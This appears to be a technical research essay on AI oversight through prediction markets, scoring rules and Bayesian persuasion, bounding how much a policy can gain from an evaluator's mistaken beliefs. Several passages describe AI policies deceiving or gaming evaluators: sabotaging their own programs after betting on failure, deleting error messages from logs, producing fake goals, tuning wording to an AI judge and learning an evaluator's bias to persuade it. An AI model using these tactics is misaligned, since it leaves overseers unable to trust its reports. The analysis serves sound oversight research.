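The expected gains are $b$ times the Kelly growth rates for the same forecasts, because both come from the same logarithm. Correcting the price exactly earns the most on average, \$3.11. Anyone can win at most \$23.03, by betting everything on "broken" and being right.

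More traders do not add to the bill. If $p_t$ is the price vector after trader $t$, the market maker's total loss when $i$ occurs is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} b\ln\frac{p_{t,i}}{p_{t-1,i}} = b\ln\frac{p_{T,i}}{p_{0,i}} \le b\ln\frac{1}{p_{0,i}}.$$

Every intermediate price appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel. Say three traders in turn move "works" to 0.70, 0.50 and 0.60, and the program turns out to be broken. The first gains \$10.99, the second gains \$5.11 and the third loses \$2.23. Before rounding, these add up to the same \$13.86 that one trader would have won by moving the price straight to 0.60. If the market opens with equal prices on $n$ outcomes, the cap is $b \ln n$, as Chen and Vaughan (2010) also show in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*. For two outcomes and $b=10$, this is \$6.93. The grader's cap is higher because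 the grader opens the market with a strong opinion that may be wrong.

Whoever funds the market can minimise their expected loss by setting the opening prices to match their own belief. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proves that the expected loss is then at most $b$ times the entropy of that belief. But the funder calculates this expectation from a belief that may be mistaken. The grader would budget \$3.25 per program, but if traders could find out exactly which programs work, the true average loss would be \$9.84. The cap of \$23.03 is safer to plan with because it holds even if the grader's belief is wrong.

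*An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (2010) bounds the loss by the range of the convex function behind the prices, so the cap depends on which function is used. With the quadratic rule and the same $b$, the worst loss from an opening price of 0.90 is \$16.20. A grader that opened at complete certainty could lose at most \$20 under this rule, but its loss would have no cap if it were a logarithmic market maker.

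Hanson's 2003 paper also describes two ways a market maker can lose more than the theorem allows. A market over many related questions may have to approximate its prices, and traders who find a pattern in the errors can keep taking money from the market maker indefinitely. Traders may also place bets they can't pay if they lose, so Hanson's market maker checks their collateral before accepting a trade.

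### What the cap covers

The cap applies to one question. If the grader opens a new market at 0.90 for every program, it has an expected loss of \$3.11 on each one. If it instead keeps its price at \$0.90, it loses \$0.30 per program, and the total has no limit either. After 77 programs, that total exceeds the most the grader could lose in a single market.

At these stakes, an expected payment of \$3.11 to traders is too much to save \$0.30 on one program. If the grader carries the corrected price over to later programs, it recovers the payment after eleven programs, assuming the correction stays accurate as the policy changes. The grader could also lower the payment by shrinking $b$. With $b = 1$, a trader earns only \$0.31 on average for correcting the price, so a trader who has to spend more than that to inspect the program will leave the error uncorrected.

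The grader could do without traders and lower its own payments along the same price curve, a little for every program it accepts. Its total spending would then never exceed \$23.03, however many programs arrived. But a perfectly honest policy could never earn more than that in total either, because the price would fall with each accepted program, whether or not the program worked. In a real market, traders who know that the programs work buy tickets on "works" and push the price back up.

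The cap also holds when a policy bets on "broken" and then sabotages its own program, but the sabotage can do far more harm than the evaluator's loss on the bet.

### When a better forecast earns money

Large exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket have no market maker of this kind. They match buyers with sellers, and a trader decides how much to buy at the prices on offer. The staking rule that Gu and colleagues propose for the Brier score is one case of a general strategy for such exchanges. Let $p$ be the truth, $q$ the market price and $f$ the trader's forecast. For a strictly proper rule with convex function $G$, the trader buys $\nabla G(f) - \nabla G(q)$, where negative entries mean selling. The expected profit is exactly

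$$\big[S(f;p) - S(q;p)\big] + D_G(q,f) - L.$$

The bracket is the trader's lead over the market in expected score. The divergence $D_G(q,f)$ is a bonus for disagreeing with the market. The last term, $L$, is what the trader loses because buying moves the price. Whenever the bonus is at least as large as this loss, a trader who beats the market on the chosen score has a positive expected profit.

In the running example, if the price of "broken" stayed at 10 cents, the informed trader's 17.9 tickets would earn \$5.38 on average, with \$3.11 for accuracy and \$2.26 for disagreement. Hanson's market maker raises the price during the purchase, which costs the trader exactly \$2.26. Gu and colleagues prove that this cost always cancels the disagreement term for automated market makers of this type, so the trader earns only the accuracy term.

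A fixed price can reward a forecaster who is less accurate than the market. In one of their examples, the market gives an outcome 50%, the truth is 60% and the forecaster says 90%. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.16 worse than the market's, but the bonus is 0.32, so the forecaster makes 0.16 on average. With a quadratic market maker, the same forecaster would lose 0.16 on average. An evaluator that doesn't move its price can therefore lose money to anyone who knows only whether that price is too high or too low.

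Their second theorem is that no essentially different strategy gives the same guarantee. For any alternative, there is some combination of truth, price and forecast for which the forecaster outscores the market but still loses money on average, even without trading costs. Strategies count as essentially the same if they differ only in scale, in the purchase of equal numbers of every ticket, or in ways that vanish as the forecast approaches the price. With two outcomes, the trader must simply bet on the side that the forecast favours. With three or more, the theorem rules out plausible strategies such as betting only on the outcome with the largest gap between forecast and price.

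The theorems assume that quoted prices add up to 1 and that buying never makes a ticket cheaper, though an extension handles the spread between buying and selling prices. They guarantee a profit, but it may be small. In the paper's tests on thousands of AI forecasts, no other strategy reliably turned accuracy into profit. A month of live trading on Kalshi also gave encouraging results, but that is a short trial, and one of the paper's five authors works for Kalshi's research group.

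### Betting on what a person will believe

A market on whether the program works can't pay out until someone finds out whether it does. For many questions people would like to ask an advanced AI, nobody can check the answer. *AI safety via market making* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) proposed settling such markets by a person's considered opinion instead.

The scheme uses two models. A predictor estimates what a person will answer to a question at the end of the procedure. An arguer then writes an argument meant to move the person's answer as far as possible from that estimate. The predictor revises its estimate after reading it, the arguer tries again, and they continue until the estimate stops changing. Training rewards the predictor for being close to the person's final answer and the arguer for how far each argument shifts the estimate. Developers then discard the arguer and use the predictor,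 which should immediately predict what the person would think after hearing every relevant argument.

Hubinger motivates this with a trader who can influence the event being traded. If "yes" costs $q$ and the trader can change its probability to $a$, a dollar spent on "yes" earns $(a-q)/q$ on average when $a$ is higher than $q$, and a dollar spent on "no" earns $(q-a)/(1-q)$ when $a$ is lower. At a price of 0.90, a trader with an argument that would lower the person's probability to 0.60 earns an average of \$3 per dollar spent on "no". If the price is stable, no remaining argument would change the person's probability much.

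The predictor's estimate can be wrong about the truth in two ways, which add up:

$$\text{estimate} - \text{truth} = (\text{estimate} - \text{final belief}) + (\text{final belief} - \text{truth}).$$

Training reduces only the first difference, as does a capped market that settles on opinion. Hanson's rule can pay fractions, so a person who ends up 99% confident can settle each "works" ticket at 99 cents. Suppose a misleading argument has raised the person's belief in a program from 0.90 to 0.99, while the true chance is still 0.60. With $b = 10$, a trader who predicted this change wins \$0.71, far below the cap, while a trader who correctly moved the price to 0.60 loses \$3.88. The market maker loses at most \$0.71 on either trade, but the grader now overpays by \$0.39 per program instead of \$0.30.

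Hubinger acknowledges that there may be equilibria in which false arguments convince the person more than true ones, and suggests cross-examination as a remedy. The arguer can question and inspect a stored copy of itself from an earlier round, and it earns a reward for exposing a lie because the exposure shifts the estimate again. This helps only if the lie leaves a trace that the person can recognise once the arguer points it out.

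The arguer can also earn reward by moving an estimate away and back, which earns nothing under the logarithmic rule that protects Hanson's market maker. If the reward for each shift equals its size, moving an estimate from 0.9 to 0.5 and back earns 0.8, and an arguer could repeat this every two rounds. Hubinger therefore requires the arguer to be *myopic*, meaning that it picks each argument only for its immediate effect, and considers this easier to check than the weaker kind of myopia that other proposals need.

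A commenter on the post still doubted that training would produce the intended result. In the commenter's example, a person estimates the number of heads among a great many coin flips but can look at only one coin at a time. If the predictor announced the right number from the start, the arguer would never earn anything. But by revealing one random coin per round, the arguer shifts the person's answer by half a head every time. Hubinger replied that an arguer that anticipates how the predictor will adapt to its habits isn't myopic in the intended sense. The commenter answered that ordinary training might well produce such an arguer.

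### Markets as overseers

The main argument for using a market to oversee AI is that the evaluator needn't know where its own mistakes are or who is best placed to find them. It sets a budget, and people or models who spot an error earn part of that budget by correcting the price. Markets have a good record where public events settle the bets. Hanson cites the Iowa Electronic Markets, which were closer to the result than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons for US presidential elections.

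The only sizeable test of Hubinger's idea offers weaker support. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, prompted two copies of the same language model to act as market maker and trader, for up to ten rounds, on questions with known answers. For the Qwen3 family, the market maker's last answer was more accurate than its first by 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. For the GPT family, the average change ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 2.7, and the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models got worse on four of the five benchmarks. No person took part, and no model was trained on the payments. The experiment also assumed that both copies argued in good faith, so it leaves out the misleading arguments that matter most here. Two copies of a model are also likely to make the same mistakes, and a trader that shares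 the evaluator's mistake has no reason to correct the price.

Everything else depends on how the market is settled. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a 2026 paper, treats a market's correctness as dependent on the integrity of whoever declares the outcome. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns of feedback loops if AI systems write the news, trade on it and settle the bets. If a policy's developers let a related model judge the outcome, the policy may be able to persuade both the evaluator and the judge.

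When an outcome can't be verified, a market can pay forecasters for agreeing with someone better informed. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a market that ends at random after some report and scores most earlier forecasts against the last one. The final forecast can stand in for the truth because a later forecaster has seen the earlier reports and also has private information. Settling an ordinary market at its closing price is harder to defend. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value, since traders can only predict what other traders will do.

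### Paying for evidence

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, settle on submitted evidence instead. Their market uses Hanson's logarithmic rule, but $b$ falls as good evidence accumulates. Suppose a trader's evidence lowers it from $b$ to $b - d$, and the trader moves the forecast from $q$ to their true belief $f$. By the trader's own probabilities, the expected payment is

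$$b\,\mathrm{KL}(f\|q) + d\,H(f),$$

where $H$ is entropy. The first term pays for correcting the forecast, and the second pays for evidence, at a rate that is higher while the question is still uncertain. In the running example, a trader who moves the price to 0.60 and submits test cases that lower $b$ from 10 to 8 expects \$3.11 plus \$1.35. Someone who submits the test cases and leaves the price alone cannot lose money. The payments still telescope, so the cap remains $b_0 \ln n$ from a uniform start, with $b_0$ the opening value of $b$.

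If an outside event will settle the question, traders do best by reporting their true beliefs and submitting all their evidence. If no such event will settle it, the market closes after $K$ pieces of evidence. Each alternative gets a score equal to the share of the evidence that supports it, and a lottery weighted towards high scores picks the winner. A trader might withhold evidence to influence this result. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader who holds $m$ pieces can shift the outcome probabilities, summed over all alternatives, by at most $m/(\tau K)$, where $\tau$ sets how random the lottery is.

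More randomness makes traders more honest but the verdict less reliable. For example, if two alternatives score 0.9 and 0.1 and a trader holds 5% of the evidence, then with $\tau = 1$ the trader can shift the probabilities by at most 0.05, but the better-supported alternative wins only 69% of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$ that alternative almost always wins, but the limit on the shift rises to 0.5. Hossain and colleagues point out that whoever runs the market can ignore the lottery's verdict and draw their own conclusion from the evidence.

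The grader would often need this. If a program passes 95 of 100 submitted tests, the lottery with $\tau = 0.1$ almost always settles on "works", although the five failures prove that the program is broken. Counting suits the application Hossain and colleagues have in mind, deciding which of several language models is better at a task. Even there, their theorems cover traders who withhold evidence but not traders who fabricate it. A language model checks the submissions, and traders who dispute its decision must put down a stake. An evaluator who adopts this market can read the evidence behind a price, but still pays too much whenever the model accepts a false submission.

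## Which mistaken beliefs can be exploited, and by how much?

A market maker's price curve limits how much the market maker can lose, whatever it believes. Without such a limit, some mistaken beliefs can make an evaluator lose any amount, while others cause no loss on average.

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an evaluator gives a program a 90% chance of working and a 20% chance of being broken. It would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth \$1 if the program works, and 20 cents for a ticket worth \$1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the evaluator spends \$1.10 and gets \$1 back. The 0.9 grader can't be made to lose for certain this way, because its 90% and 10% add up to 100%, but it still loses on average.

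Another Dutch book works against people who change their minds in the wrong way. Say half of all programs work, and an automated review gives each program a good or a bad report, equally often. A good report should raise the probability that the program works to 70%, and a bad one should lower it to 30%. The evaluator accepts all this beforehand, but after a good report it jumps to 90%. A bookmaker can exploit the jump with three trades:

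- Before the report, buy a "works" ticket from the evaluator for 70 cents, on the condition that a bad report cancels the sale.
- Also before the report, pay 10 cents for a ticket worth 20 cents if the report is bad.
- After a good report, sell the "works" ticket back for 90 cents.

If the report is good, the bookmaker makes 20 cents on the resale and loses 10 cents on the side bet. If the report is bad, the first sale is cancelled and the bookmaker makes 10 cents on the side bet. The bookmaker gains 10 cents either way. If the evaluator moved too little, to 60%, the bookmaker could trade the "works" ticket in the opposite direction, make a smaller side bet, and gain 5 cents for certain.

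### Overreaction and underreaction

Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) point out in *The Perils of Overreaction* that this bookmaker has a lot of power, because he trades both before and after the report and sees the report himself. They study a weaker opponent, who shares the agent's prior and knows how the agent updates but doesn't see which signal the agent received. After the signal, this opponent offers a menu of deals, and the agent takes one or walks away.

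An agent *overreacts* to a signal if the correct belief lies between the prior and the agent's updated belief. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that an opponent can make such an agent's average loss arbitrarily large. If an agent *underreacts* to every signal, its updated belief always lies between the prior and the correct belief, and no menu can make the agent lose on average.

The evaluator that jumps to 90% after a good report overreacts, since the correct probability is 70%. Suppose an opponent offers it a deal in which it gains 1 if the program works and loses 8 if the program is broken. At 90% the deal looks worth 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1, so the evaluator accepts. At 70% it is worth 0.7 − 2.4 = −1.7. The evaluator refuses the deal after a bad report, so the opponent can offer it without knowing which report the evaluator saw. Good reports come half the time, so the evaluator loses an average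 of 0.85 per offer. Multiplying both payoffs by a thousand raises the average loss to 850 without changing the evaluator's choices. An evaluator that moves only to 60% would value the original deal at 0.6 − 3.2 = −2.6 and refuse it.

An underreacting evaluator accepts some bad deals. Suppose it moves to 60% after a good report and 40% after a bad one, when the correct probabilities are 70% and 30%. After a bad report, a deal that pays 1 or costs 0.6 looks worth 0.04 but is actually worth −0.12. The evaluator also accepts this deal after a good report, when it is worth 0.52, so it gains 0.20 per offer on average. It also gains on average from any other single deal that it wrongly accepts after a bad report. A deal's value is linear in the probability, so a deal that is attractive at 40% but not at 30% must also be attractive at 50%, and its value at 50% is its average value over the two reports.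 The proof extends this to menus of any size by induction.

The proof of the first result may not apply if much stronger signals are also possible, because a mild overreaction to a weak signal could then stay within the range of beliefs that a correct updater might hold. With only two possible signals, this problem does not arise, and the agent is safe from exploitation exactly when its belief never goes beyond the correct one or crosses to the wrong side of the prior.

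The assumption that the opponent doesn't see the signal is the more worrying one for AI oversight. An opponent who saw it could offer the second deal only after bad reports, gain 0.12 each time, and raise the stakes at will. A policy often writes the log or summary that the evaluator reads, so it may know exactly what the evaluator has seen, and in that case underreacting doesn't protect the evaluator.

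An evaluator can overreact to evidence simply by counting it twice. If a good report favours "works" over "broken" by 7 to 3, an evaluator that starts at even odds and treats two summaries of the report as independent will reach odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, instead of 70%. An opponent can also exploit confirmation bias, which can lead an evaluator to mistake bad reports for good ones. Suppose this happens with 10% of bad reports, and the evaluator is offered a deal that gains 3 if the answer is "works" and loses 7 if it is "broken". When the evaluator accepts after reading the report correctly, it breaks even on average, and when it accepts after a misreading, it loses 4 on average. The overall loss averages 0.2 per offer. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that an opponent can profit from any positive rate of such misreadings.

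They also cite experiments in which people mostly underreact when the probabilities are spelled out, and surveys in which professional forecasters, households and investors overreact to news. One proposed explanation is that people overreact when the situation is complex. Someone reviewing a long piece of AI-written code is probably in a situation more like the forecasters' than the experimental subjects', though neither group was reviewing code.

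### Wrong priors and limited stakes

An evaluator that follows Bayes' rule can still overreact to evidence if its prior is wrong. Suppose it starts with a 60% belief in the good state when the correct prior is 50%. Its belief rises to 78% after a good report and falls to 39% after a bad one, when the correct beliefs are 70% and 30%. It overreacts to the good report, because 78% is further from the correct prior than 70% is, and underreacts to the bad one, because 39% is closer to that prior than 30% is. With two states and two signals, a wrong prior always causes overreaction to one of the signals. In this example, consider a deal that gains 1 in the good state and loses 3 in the bad state. After a good report, the evaluator values the deal at 0.11, but its correct expected value is −0.20.

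The losses are unlimited only because the opponent chooses the stakes. Suppose the best and worst payoffs of a deal $u$ differ by at most $M$. If the evaluator holds the belief $\hat x$ and the correct belief is $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}[u] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat x}[u] - M\,\mathrm{TV}(x,\hat x) \;\ge\; -M\,\mathrm{TV}(x,\hat x),$$

where TV is total variation distance. The second step holds because the evaluator accepts only deals that look at least break-even. In the first example $M$ is 9 and the distance is 0.2, so the loss can't exceed 1.8. The actual loss is 1.7, and the remaining 0.1 is the profit the evaluator expected. For the 0.9 grader, $M$ is 1 and the distance is 0.3, which gives the familiar overpayment of 0.30.

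An evaluator can set $M$ without knowing how wrong its beliefs are. Since the distance is never more than 1, the loss on one deal is never more than $M$. But $M$ has to include everything that depends on the decision. A grader may pay at most \$1 per program, but if its approval also sends the program to a bank's payment system, far more than \$1 is at stake.

### Persuading an evaluator who makes no mistakes

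A policy can also gain by choosing what the evidence will reveal, even if the evaluator fully understands what the policy is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation but must report its full outcome.

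The same example can be told with work in place of defendants. Thirty per cent of the work is good, and the evaluator approves any piece that is at least 50% likely to be good. Without evidence the evaluator approves nothing, and with a perfect test it approves 30%. The test that wins the policy the most approvals passes all the good work and three-sevenths of the bad. Half of the work that passes is then good, which just meets the evaluator's threshold, so the evaluator approves 60% of all the work.

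Bayes' rule requires only that the beliefs a test can produce in a correct evaluator average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, for any spread of beliefs with that average, some test produces it. Let $v(\mu)$ be the sender's payoff when the evaluator's belief is $\mu$. The *concave closure* of $v$ is the lowest concave function that is nowhere below $v$, and its value at the prior is the most a sender can get on average. Here $v$ jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. Its concave closure is the line $2\mu$ up to that point, which gives 0.6 at a prior of 0.3.

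With the test, the evaluator decides correctly on 70% of the work, the same as if it rejected everything. But if the policy earns a reward of 1 for each approval, its average reward is 0.60, while the average true value of its work is 0.30. The reward exceeds the true value even though the evaluator has no mistaken belief, because it gives the full reward to work that is only 50% likely to be good. If the reward for each piece of work equaled the evaluator's probability that it is good, the average reward would be 0.30, equal to the true value.

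### What a wrong prior adds

Now suppose the evaluator thinks that 40% of work is good. The policy can let two-thirds of the bad work pass, and the evaluator will still be 50% confident that whatever passes is good. The evaluator then approves 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3, or about 77%, of all work.

| Evaluator's prior | Bad work that passes | Work approved | Good share of approved work | Correct decisions |
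|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 47.5% | 63% | 82.5% |
| 30% (the truth) | 43% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 40% | 67% | 77% | 39% | 53% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

At a reward of 1 per approval, the policy gets about 0.47 in excess reward from an evaluator with the 40% prior. It would get 0.30 of this by designing the test even if the evaluator's prior were correct, and the mistaken prior adds the other 0.17.

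Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, give the general method. If the sender's prior is $p^S$ and the receiver's is $p^R$, and a test result leads the sender to the belief $q^S$, the receiver's belief is

$$q^R(\theta) = \frac{q^S(\theta)\,p^R(\theta)/p^S(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} q^S(\theta')\,p^R(\theta')/p^S(\theta')}.$$

The formula doesn't depend on which test produced the result, so we can write the sender's payoff as a function of the sender's own belief and take the concave closure as before. In the example, the evaluator reaches 50% when the correct belief is 9/23, about 39%. The line from zero to that point gives a payoff of 0.3 ÷ 0.391 ≈ 0.77.

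This formula also shows how much the reward rule matters. Suppose the evaluator with the 40% prior gives a reward equal to its belief that the work is good, instead of a reward for each approval. With no evidence, the reward is 0.40. The test that wins 77% approval lowers the evaluator's average belief to 0.38, so the excess reward is 0.08 instead of 0.47. When work is simply good or bad, honest evidence can never raise the average belief of an evaluator that starts out too optimistic.

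A truthful test can increase an evaluator's average overestimate when there are three or more possible qualities. Alonso and Câmara imagine a politician who wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a project that may be worth 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, for an expected value of 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them 10%, 40% and 50%, for an expected value of 1.7. The politician expects that revealing the exact value would lower the bureaucrat's estimate. But the politician can run a pilot that shows only whether the value is 1.5. If it isn't, which the politician considers 90% likely, the bureaucrat's estimate rises to 1.83. If it is, the estimate falls to 1.5. The politician therefore expects the bureaucrat's estimate to average 1.8 after the pilot. If the politician's probabilities are right, the pilot increases the bureaucrat's average overestimate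 from 0.6 to 0.7.

They prove that a sender can find a test like this for all but exceptional pairs of priors if there are at least three states, the receiver's action depends only on an expected value, and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action and always responds to it.

A wrong prior can also protect the evaluator, as the 20% row of the table shows, and *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2024) gives a less obvious case. A company cares only whether a factory will be profitable, and its consultant cares only whether it will be sustainable. The company knows how likely each is but wrongly treats them as unrelated, so the consultant has to recommend profitable but unsustainable projects more often to keep its trust. The company's chance of deciding correctly, by its own standard, rises from 60% to 64.3%, and the consultant's success rate falls from 95% to 90.7%.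 The mistake helps the company because it leads the company to underestimate how often its interests and the consultant's agree, whereas overestimating it would not help.

All these models assume that the receiver knows how the sender produced the evidence and that the sender reports the results honestly. An agent that deletes error messages from a log breaks both assumptions, so 77% isn't the upper limit on what deception can achieve. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes using the persuasion model to analyze misaligned AI systems and studying how robust it is to receivers who make errors or have limited reasoning ability.

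### Biased updating and repeated messages

In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) answer part of this question for receivers whose belief is a fixed function $D$ of the correct belief $\mu$, whatever test produced it. Many common biases have this form, and so does updating correctly from a different prior. If the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, the highest payoff the sender can achieve is the concave closure of $v(D(\mu))$ at the prior.

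Take an evaluator with the correct prior of 30% that moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the correct belief. To bring it to 50%, the policy needs evidence strong enough to justify a belief of

$$0.3 + \frac{0.5 - 0.3}{\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is one half, the evidence must justify a belief of 70% for the evaluator to approve. The evaluator then approves 43% of the work instead of 60%, and 87% of its decisions are correct. If $\alpha$ is below about 0.29, no evidence is strong enough to win approval. An evaluator that moves its belief twice as far as it should needs evidence that justifies a belief of only 40%, and it approves 75% of the work.

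Bias can make people easier or harder to persuade, depending on the payoffs. De Clippel and Zhang prove that no two updating rules of this kind can be ranked across every possible set of payoffs, provided each $D$ is invertible. At the extremes, a receiver who never changes their mind is the worst for the sender, and one who believes whatever the sender suggests is the best.

The order and number of messages can matter a great deal when the receiver doesn't update correctly, though they make no difference when it does. Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a sender can gain by sending messages one after another to a receiver who underreacts. Suppose the half-moving evaluator sees a test result that proves the work is bad. Its belief that the work is good falls only to 15%, so the policy can run a second test, which good work always passes and bad work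 passes 3.1% of the time. A pass on this test is enough for the evaluator to approve. Total approval rises from 42.9% to 44.6%, and all the additional approvals are of bad work.

A sender gains little from a receiver who underreacts to evidence, and Azrieli and Das show that the sender's power over such a receiver stays limited however long the sequence is. They contrast this with a result by Levy and colleagues, in which a sender can lead receivers who ignore correlations between messages to almost any beliefs. Double-counting evidence is therefore a much more dangerous error than underreacting to it.

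Even an empty message, one containing no information, can help the sender. Some people give their prior too little weight each time they update, an error called *base-rate neglect*. In a common model, the evaluator replaces the prior odds with their square root before adding the new evidence, so an empty message moves an evaluator who starts at 30% to 40%. In the approval example, a single well-designed test wins 76% approval from this evaluator. Sending an empty message first increases that to 87%, and enough empty messages would bring it close to 100%.

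Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, shows that under some regularity conditions, the timing of signals never matters if and only if the updating rule is *divisible*, meaning that the receiver reaches the same belief whether it processes several signals together or one at a time. Rules that simply exaggerate or discount the strength of every signal are divisible, provided they give the prior its proper weight. An evaluator with such a rule may still be easy to persuade, but splitting up the evidence won't make it easier to persuade.

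### Learning the evaluator's bias

A sender has to know the receiver's bias to exploit it fully, but Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* that keeping the bias secret gives an evaluator little protection. In their model, the sender doesn't know $\alpha$ and sees only what the receiver does in each round. They measure the sender's *regret*, the total payoff it loses compared with a sender that knew $\alpha$ from the start.

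An ordinary binary search for $\alpha$ has regret that grows like $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. The sender can do better because evidence slightly stronger than necessary still wins approval and wastes only a little, while evidence slightly too weak wins nothing. The algorithm therefore starts with evidence strong enough for a very unresponsive receiver and weakens it in steps. After each refusal, it goes back to the last evidence that succeeded and squares the step size. The steps shrink from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, and the sixth step size is about one in four billion.

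The regret then grows like $\log\log T$, which increases by only about a third between a thousand rounds and a million. Pan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a slower growth rate. Their result also holds for any finite number of states and actions. However, the receiver's bias must be underreaction of this linear kind, and it must stay fixed, so the result doesn't cover an evaluator that learns from its mistakes.

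### Removing the incentive to deceive

Michael Cohen's *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* describes an agent meant to have no reason to exploit mistaken beliefs. The agent and the evaluator see the same actions, observations and rewards. The agent is uncertain about the evaluator's prior over states of the world and about the evaluator's utility function. It assumes that the evaluator updates by Bayes' rule, samples a possible history of the world from the resulting belief, and gives a reward equal to the utility of that history.

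The agent treats this reward as evidence about what the evaluator values. It chooses actions to maximise the expected utility of the states that actually occur, rather than the reward. Cohen conjectures that such an agent won't try to deceive the evaluator. The agent learns more about the utility function from rewards when the evaluator knows what is going on, so it benefits from keeping the evaluator well informed.

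Suppose a real goal is worth 10 per step, and a fake that looks identical is worth −1. The agent has a trick that produces the fake, but the evaluator believes the trick probably does nothing. When the apparent goal appears, the evaluator thinks it is 80% likely to be real and gives an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 per step. A reward-maximising agent would use the trick and stay at the fake for ever, receiving 8.8 more per step than the fake is worth. Cohen's agent, once it is confident about the utility function, values the fake at −1 and tries to reach the real goal.

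One reader objected that the agent does what is best by its own prior, which may differ from the evaluator's. A rational evaluator who disagreed with the agent about the world would choose rewards that steer the agent towards whatever the evaluator thinks best, rather than give rewards the way the agent assumes. The design may therefore remove the agent's incentive to deceive but create one for the evaluator. Cohen agreed with the reasoning but didn't consider it a serious problem, because a human evaluator would be wise to report honestly rather than assume they know something the AI doesn't.

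That reply depends on the agent being better informed, and the no-deception claim is still a conjecture. It is also unclear how developers would build such an agent, since ordinary reinforcement learning would favour the trick in Cohen's example.

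## Does keeping a policy close to a trusted one limit the gain?

Nobody has built the agent in Cohen's proposal, but developers routinely limit how far training moves a policy from one they trust, which is a simpler safeguard. In RLHF, the training algorithm usually subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference policy. Developers hope that an evaluator who judges the reference policy's work fairly well will also judge similar work fairly well.

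### The basic bound

Let $e(y)$ be the evaluator's error on a piece of work $y$, meaning its reward minus its true value. Overpayment is the average of $e$ over a policy's work, so

$$O(\pi) - O(\pi_0) = \sum_y \big[\pi(y) - \pi_0(y)\big]\, e(y).$$

Suppose the largest and smallest errors differ by at most $M$. Adding a constant to $e$ leaves the sum unchanged, so we can take $e$ to lie between 0 and $M$. Outputs that became less likely then add nothing to the sum. Outputs that became more likely add at most $M$ times their total gain in probability, which is the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so

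$$O(\pi) - O(\pi_0) \;\le\; M\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0) \;\le\; M\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}.$$

The 0.9 grader's errors range from −0.1 to 0.9, so $M = 1$. Of the stronger earlier model's programs, 72% worked, 8% passed the tests but were broken, and 20% failed the tests. Of the new policy's programs, 60% work, 40% pass but are broken, and none fail. The total variation distance between the two is 0.32, which limits the rise in overpayment to 0.32. The KL divergence is 0.53 nats, which limits the rise to 0.52. The actual rise is 0.30.

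A policy can also move far from the trusted one without gaining anything from the evaluator's errors. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of an evaluator that overrates all work by the same amount, so no change in behaviour can increase the excess reward. How close a policy gets to the limit depends on how well its changes line up with the errors, and therefore on what it knows about them.

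Wahi also warns against measuring a policy's distance from the trusted one in edits. A one-line change to a model's instructions can greatly alter its behaviour. In one production system, a revised prompt used the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

Many reward models have no highest score, so $M$ may be infinite. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, replaces the range with a condition on the tails. Mroueh's theorem is about rewards, but the same argument works for errors. Call the error *sub-Gaussian* with scale $\sigma$ if, under the reference policy, $\ln \mathbb{E}\,e^{t(e-\bar e)} \le t^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $t$, where $\bar e$ is the average error. Roughly, extreme errors are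 then no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, gives for any $t > 0$

$$t\,\big[O(\pi) - O(\pi_0)\big] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} e^{t(e-\bar e)} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing the best $t$ leaves

$$O(\pi) - O(\pi_0) \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}.$$

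An error with range $M$ has $\sigma \le M/2$, which gives the Pinsker bound again. For normally distributed errors, a policy can reach the limit exactly, because shifting the whole distribution up by $m$ produces a KL divergence of $m^2/2\sigma^2$ nats. If the tails fall off only exponentially, the limit has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

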